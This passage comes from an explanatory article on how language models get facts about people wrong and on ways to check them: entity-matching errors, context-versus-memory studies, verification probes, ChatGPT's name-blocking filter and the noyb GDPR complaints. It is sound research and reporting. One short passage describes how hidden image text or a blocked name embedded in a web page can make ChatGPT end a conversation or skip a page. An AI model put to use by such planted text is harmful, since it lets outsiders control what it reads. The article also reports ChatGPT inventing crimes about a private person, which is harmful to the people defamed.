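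Haiku and Sonnet agreed on only 157 pairs (42%), and on 96 of those both were unsure. They disagreed on 215 pairs, but in only 11 of these did one answer "same" and the other "different". In the other 204, only one model was unsure. This was usually Haiku, which was unsure on 285 pairs overall, compared with 111 for Sonnet.

The two models also agreed on one wrong match. Both were highly confident that seven pairs were the same person. Choi's manual review confirmed six, but the seventh matched Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, two people with different given names who had worked with the same group. Shared coauthors are weak evidence in such a case because members of one laboratory tend to have many coauthors in common. A check on Professor R's students could go wrong in the same way.

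A shared name can override evidence that a model has already used correctly. In *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), models judged whether two descriptions referred to the same historical person from the Mongol world. With the names visible, the small model Qwen3-8B made 13 errors, all of which merged two different people. It had told ten of those pairs apart when the names were hidden. In some cases it merged the people despite citing conflicting roles, dates or family lines in its explanation.

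Identifiers help with this, but a database may assign them wrongly. Choi found that OpenAlex had split one researcher, Lijun Sun, across five identifiers. OpenAlex's main entry for "Long Chen" combined several people into one record with more than 490 works and over 120 institutions. A program that used this identifier would get the coauthors of all those people. Anyone using a database entry should first check that its institutions and dates could belong to one career.

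If it is unclear which person a question is about, the model should ask. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 66 of its 105 replies about Ireland, 43 of 150 about Poland, and 31 of 150 about the Netherlands, but never for Vilnius or Tallinn, where there was less room for confusion. The other three models answered without asking. A program that runs without a user can't ask, but it can leave a doubtful match unresolved.

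The model should also discard what it found about a namesake. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) told its human annotators, who were checking claims in biographies, to count evidence about a namesake neither for nor against a claim. If the other Professor R's page doesn't mention A, that is no reason to remove A from the list.

### A partial list presented as complete

If the chatbot names A, F, G and H and adds "these were all her students", that claim is false, because R had six. Precision is still 4/4 and recall 4/6, since both count only names, but a reader may now conclude that the two missing people never studied under R. The record made this new error possible, since readers would have had little reason to trust such a claim about the closed-book list.

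Żatuchin's study shows how a partial list can mislead. Żatuchin detected people's names in the replies directly and also compared the replies with a list of 939 professionals found through LinkedIn. The comparison found no named individuals in the 600 replies about Poland, but direct detection found that 31% of those replies named someone. The models had named people who were not among the 255 Poles on the list.

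Across all markets, the list matched 128 of 27,293 strings that looked like names, which is the 0.5% in the paper's title. That figure understates how well the list did, because most of those strings were not people. The 128 matches are equal to about 7% of the 1,876 strings that the direct method accepted as individuals. The software also couldn't handle names that began with a letter outside the basic English alphabet, so one car salesperson in the Baltic states appeared in 19 replies and never counted as a match. A name may therefore go unmatched even when it is in the record.

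Searches can also produce partial lists when the model stops too early. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches by eight open models on hard questions that require many web pages. In 22.9% of these searches, the first decisive mistake was that the model never looked for, or never opened, a source it needed. A chatbot asked to list Professor R's students might read her Wikipedia page and stop, although her university's thesis catalogue lists all six.

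The language of a question may also affect whether a model names someone. On nine questions that Żatuchin asked in both English and the local language, 37% of the English replies named an individual, compared with 16% of the local-language replies. With only nine questions, the difference could be due to chance, but it is still prudent to search in both languages for a professor who worked abroad.

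The model's answer should reflect how complete the record is. Whoever supplies the record can mark its coverage as "complete to 2020", "partial" or "unknown", and tell the model to word its answer accordingly. If the coverage is unknown, a good reply would be "This genealogy lists four doctoral students of Professor R; there may be others." If another source gives a total, the model can be more exact. For example, if a university biography credits R with six doctoral students, the model can say that two are missing from the genealogy, though not who they are.

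### Memory overriding the record

A model with the right record in its context may still answer from memory. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by giving the model a source that contradicts what it remembers. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and supplied a false answer to each, stated as fact.

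When the false statement came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model answered first and the user then presented the statement as a new source that disagreed, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. A model is therefore less likely to follow the genealogy if the user asks for R's students, gets five names and only then pastes it in than if the user supplies it with the question.

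Resistance was stronger for well-known subjects. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false statement in 84.6% of cases for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 53.8% for those with the most. A famous professor's name may therefore encourage the model to answer from memory and also make it less likely to accept a correction. The second effect is less certain when the question is about her students, because Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about films, books and similar works, and a model may have no firm memory of the students that would conflict with a correction.

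Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed instructions to answer only from the document almost every time, but they followed instructions to use their own knowledge in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

Fouilhé and colleagues found less stable behavior among 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Simply rewording the question changed how often a model answered from memory by as much as 95 percentage points (their abstract gives 80). Larger models relied on memory more. Training after the base stage had no consistent effect. It reduced the use of memory by about 13 points on average in the Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 in one version of Ministral.

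The models also answered from memory more often for some types of fact than for others, averaging 58% of the time for a country's official language, 18% for a book's author and 7% for a company's founder. The low figures are partly because many of the smaller models could not name a book's author even without a conflicting statement. Models probably can't usually name a researcher's doctoral students either, which makes them more likely to follow a supplied record.

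In every model they tested, replacing the single contradictory sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the model follow the source more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. So it should help to write a record as a short, consistent text ("R supervised four doctoral theses at Leeds, by A, F, G and H"), supply it before the model answers, and tell the model to use nothing else.

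The statements in these experiments were false, so a model that followed them 99% of the time was wrong just as often. Similarly, if the genealogy lists B as R's student by mistake, a chatbot that relies on it will repeat the mistake and cite the entry. Telling a model to rely on the record makes sense only if the record is more reliable than the model's memory. A university's thesis catalogue is very likely to be more reliable about a professor's students, but a page anyone can edit is much less likely to be.

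### A weak page preferred to a good one

Web search often returns several relevant pages, and the model has to select which to use. In 16.5% of the failures that Liang and colleagues examined, the first decisive mistake was relying on a source without checking it. Typically, the model treated the preview text in the search results as conclusive or accepted a secondary page without opening the original. In another 11.3%, the model found a correct fact but attached it to the wrong person, role or relation. Listing a coauthor as a student would be an error of this kind.

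These are shares of failures, not of all searches. The models got about half the questions wrong, on tests designed to be difficult. A single annotator labeled each case with one cause, so the boundaries between causes are uncertain. Even so, the two mistakes together account for more than a quarter of the failures. In both, the model had found something relevant but used it badly.

The sources a model reads may also influence whom it names. In Żatuchin's data, replies that named an individual took 3.5% of their citations from sites run by a single professional, compared with 0.9% for replies that named nobody. They also cited specialist listing sites more often (11.0% against 6.8%) and social networks less. The data can't show that having a website causes a person to be named. Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the owner of a company that sells measurements of how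 visible people and firms are in AI answers. Still, a similar bias is plausible for academics. A former student whose homepage names their doctoral supervisor is easy to find, while one who left research in 1995 may appear only in a library catalogue.

Before searching, it helps to rank sources by how directly each records the relation. For a doctorate, the thesis and the university's own records come first, then a genealogy that cites them, then the laboratory's page and the former student's own site. News stories, forum posts and coauthor lists can suggest where to look but shouldn't count as confirmation. The model should open the page it cites, and if it has only a weak source, it should say so beside the name. Ranking by type of site isn't enough on its own, as the false papers on Zenodo show.

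Better instructions can help a model correct some failed searches. Liang and colleagues had a second model find the step where each search went wrong and describe what to do instead. When Kimi K2.6 resumed its failed searches on one test with this advice, it corrected 17.4% of them, and its overall accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. Most failures remained, even though the second model was told from the start that the answers it was reviewing were wrong. Someone reading a plausible list of Professor R's students wouldn't know whether it was wrong.

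## Checking and blocking names after they are generated

A check on the chatbot's first five names for Professor R should keep her student A and remove the coauthor B, the colleague's student C, and D and E, whom nobody could trace. Each check below catches some kinds of false name and misses others, and most also remove true names.

### Asking about each name separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft without any outside source. The method needs only the original question and a model that can follow instructions:

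1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

In their illustration, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her.

For Professor R, a good question would be "Who supervised C's doctorate?" It starts from the student, as theses and biographies usually do, and unlike "Was C a student of R?", it doesn't suggest an answer. In a few examples from Dhuliawala and colleagues, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. In their test on 55 lists from Wikipedia categories, precision was 0.19 with yes/no questions and 0.22 with open ones, a small difference for so few lists.

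In their main test of lists, Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, answered 56 questions built from Wikidata, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" They also varied whether the model had its draft in its input while answering the checking questions, because a model tends to repeat a false name that appears there.

| Method | True names per answer | False names per answer | Precision |
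|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Questions answered together, draft hidden | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Each question answered alone, draft hidden | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The most precise version removed 77% of the false names, but it also removed 36% of the true ones, a substantial loss, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining names were still false. The final answers contained only about one name each, although Wikidata typically had around 600 correct names per question.

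Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, since a correct answer can show that a name is wrong. "Chicago" is the correct answer about Clinton, and it rules her out of the list. Still, the model could often supply the fact needed to reject a name it had just written.

The method did better on biographies. With an extra step that compared each answer with the draft, the share of correct claims rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That is roughly nine correct claims per biography both before and after, while wrong claims fell from about seven to between three and four. Current models can recall far more facts than Llama 65B, so they would probably answer more of the checking questions correctly, but their drafts also contain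 fewer errors to remove. The size of the benefit today is therefore uncertain.

Separate questions should work best on C, if the model can recall who C's real supervisor was. For D and E, the model may well reply that it doesn't know, but it may say the same about A if A is obscure. A program that deletes every unconfirmed name would then remove A along with the invented names. Checking five names takes about eight prompts instead of one: the draft, the list of questions, five answers and the rewrite. The five answers can run at the same time, so the extra delay is smaller than the extra computation.

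### Repeating the question

Another check is to ask the same question several times, each in a new conversation, and keep the names that recur. This requires neither access to the model's internals nor a record to check the names against. It works when the model is guessing among many options, because if a thousand invented names are equally likely, the same one will rarely come up twice. DeepSeek-V3 was guessing in this way when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

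This check fails when the model has a strong prior for a false name. Suppose a program asks for R's students five times and keeps any name that appears in at least three replies. If the model writes a particular stock name in 60% of its replies and recalls A in 30%, independently each time, the stock name has a 68% chance of being kept and A has a 16% chance. Asking more often makes the false name look more reliable. With 25 replies and a threshold of 13, the stock name's chance rises to about 85% and A's falls to about 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the developer "Marcus Chen" in 100 replies out of 100, so that name would pass any threshold.

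B could also recur, because models tend to repeat answers closely associated with the question. A program can filter out stock names by asking the question without R's name, as in the earlier test, and discarding any name that is just as common in those replies, but this would not filter out B.

Researchers often summarize repeated replies with a single number, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies spread over groups that share the same meaning. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested it on Llama 3.3 70B. It separated right from wrong answers to short trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81, but scored only 0.71 on the names, dates and other details in long answers. Counting names in lists, which they did not test, may be easier because a program can count each name separately, though it has to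 recognize "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" as possibly the same person. Generating ten replies costs about ten times as much as generating one.

### Reading the probabilities of the words

The token probabilities in a single reply also give evidence of the model's uncertainty. The simplest score for a token is −log p, where p is its probability, so an unlikely token gets a high score. The score for a name is the average of its tokens' scores.

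With the earlier probabilities for "Elena Vasquez" (10%, 40% and 99%), the scores are 2.30, 0.92 and 0.01, for an average of 1.08. If a real student has an unusual first name, the probabilities might be 1%, 95% and 99%, for an average of 1.56, and the true name looks more doubtful than the invented one. The invented name scores lower because token probabilities measure how predictable a name is, and stock names are very predictable.

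Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested five such scores on HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies are divided into 18,785 short units, such as names, dates and ordinary words, and 15% of these units are false. The researchers ran the text through 17 open models to get the probabilities. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B, with each score's threshold set to give the best F1.

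| Score | What it adds to token probability | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | How widely probability spreads over alternative tokens | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | Whether the alternatives would change the meaning | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | How much each token matters to the sentence | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | Attention to keywords and to doubts about earlier words | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

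CCP had a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, the same as flagging every unit as false. Focus was the best of the five, but out of 1,000 units it would catch about 99 of the 150 false ones and wrongly flag about 160 correct ones. Larger models made little difference in most cases.

Errors were also more common later in a sentence. The share of false words rose from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six, yet simple probability scores missed more errors toward the end, where the models were overconfident. This is a problem for lists of students, which usually come at the end of a sentence. However, HalluEntity is a weak test of invented people because only 13.4% of the words in people's names were false. This was the lowest rate for any kind of name, probably because the prompts supplied the name of each biography's subject.

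These scores take almost no extra computation if the software already reports token probabilities. Otherwise, someone has to run the finished text through another model, as Yeh and colleagues did.

### Reading the model's activations

Obeso and colleagues got better results from activations. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, label each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported or not. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations for each token as the model writes it. In its simplest form, the probe calculates

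p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from the labeled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability that the token belongs to a false detail. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. A second version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Caught" is the share of false details that each method finds when it wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

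| Method | Long answers, AUROC | Long answers, caught | Trivia, AUROC | Trivia, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

How useful a probe is depends on how many of the names are false. If 30 names out of 100 are false, a probe that flags 70% of false names and 10% of true ones will flag 21 false names and 7 true ones. If only 5 are false, it will flag 3 or 4 false names and 9 or 10 true ones, so most of its warnings will be mistaken.

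Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model mid-answer and make it abstain. On SimpleQA, the model without a probe attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing errors meaningfully with the probe also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use.

The probe is suited to D and E but not to B or C. Obeso and colleagues designed it to find fabricated details, and they acknowledge that false relations between real people are largely outside its scope. The probe could also learn to flag A simply because few pages mention A, since any detail that Claude could not find enough information about was labeled false in the training data.

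Running a probe adds very little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. The main expense is labeling the training examples, and Obeso and colleagues have published their labeled examples. A probe needs access to a model's weights, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, but they could run the chatbot's answer through an open model that has a probe. In tests across five open models, applying a probe to another model's text usually lowered its AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

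### Looking each name up

A program can check a draft against database records, which provide evidence that does not depend on the model. It needs the names in the draft, the relation to check and a suitable database. Looking up each supposed student's own entry is better than checking only the supposed supervisor's list of students, because the student's entry may name a different supervisor.

Each lookup has three possible results. A's entry lists R as supervisor, which confirms the draft. C's entry lists R's colleague, which contradicts the draft unless C had two supervisors. D has no entry, which leaves the question open unless the record is complete. A program should mark names it cannot find as unconfirmed rather than delete them. With the genealogy in the previous example, deleting them would remove two of R's six students even if the model had recalled them correctly.

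Looking things up on the open web also produces errors. Obeso and colleagues tested their labeling method on paraphrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. Claude found 729 of them (81%) but also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. Those details came from Wikipedia, so supporting text was available online. The rate of false flags would probably be higher for a student recorded only in a library catalogue.

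A database check takes about one query per name. Checking a whole biography against the web takes much more work, because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, and each may need several searches and model calls.

### Blocking a name altogether

All of these checks happen before anyone complains, but the developer can also stop the chatbot from mentioning a person after that person complains. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behavior with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley of George Washington University and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

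Ars Technica traced the practice of blocking names to Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. That month, Turley wrote that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. OpenAI did not explain the individual blocks, and 404 Media found no obvious reason for Zittrain's.

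The filter was separate from the model, so it did not correct the model's errors. It kept ChatGPT from repeating the accusations against Hood and Turley, but it also blocked every true statement about them, including that the accusations were false. It did not apply to OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to access the same models.

The filter also blocked a name no matter whom it referred to. Many people are named David Mayer, and Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes one, which ChatGPT would have refused to provide. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that the block might have concerned a theater historian who had earlier been confused, because of terrorist watch lists, with a wanted man who used the same name. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake,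 and removed the block within days. Blocking "Elena Vasquez" to suppress a stock name would cause the same problem for real people with that name.

Other people could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that hiding the name "David Mayer" in faint text in an image could end a conversation. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

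### The noyb complaints

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a stronger claim than a request for a filter. It requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand the correction or erasure of false data. The Austrian nonprofit noyb has filed two GDPR complaints against OpenAI.

noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes the first complaint, filed with the Austrian regulator in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birth date for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also hide all other information about him.

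The second complaint, noyb (2025), went to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes were invented, but his hometown and number of sons were correct. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply. The complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to be accurate about Holmen, and it suggests a fine.

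The Decoder, a news site about AI, could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Without the full chat history, it could not rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced the reply. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was off at the time and that the story also came up in other accounts, but had not shared evidence of this.

ChatGPT later began searching the web when people asked about a person, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that it then stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Grounding answers in search results therefore ended the false output without correcting the model. noyb objects that false data may remain inside the system and that the GDPR applies to that data even if no user sees it.

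That argument fits a database better than a language model. If the model invented the murders while writing its reply, there may be no stored statement to erase, and the nearest equivalent to a correction is training it to answer differently. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026, Jansen raises the prior legal question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Jansen's answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact, so by that standard it would probably count as personal data.

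Neither case has produced a decision, so regulators have not yet said whether blocking a name, or searching the web before answering, is enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. EU rules generally give the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator where a company has its main establishment, and OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin. noyb had argued that the Dublin office made no real decisions about ChatGPT, but both complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the Schrems case, records that the Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement and that the complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases. Ireland had taken over the Holmen complaint by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending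 in late November 2026.
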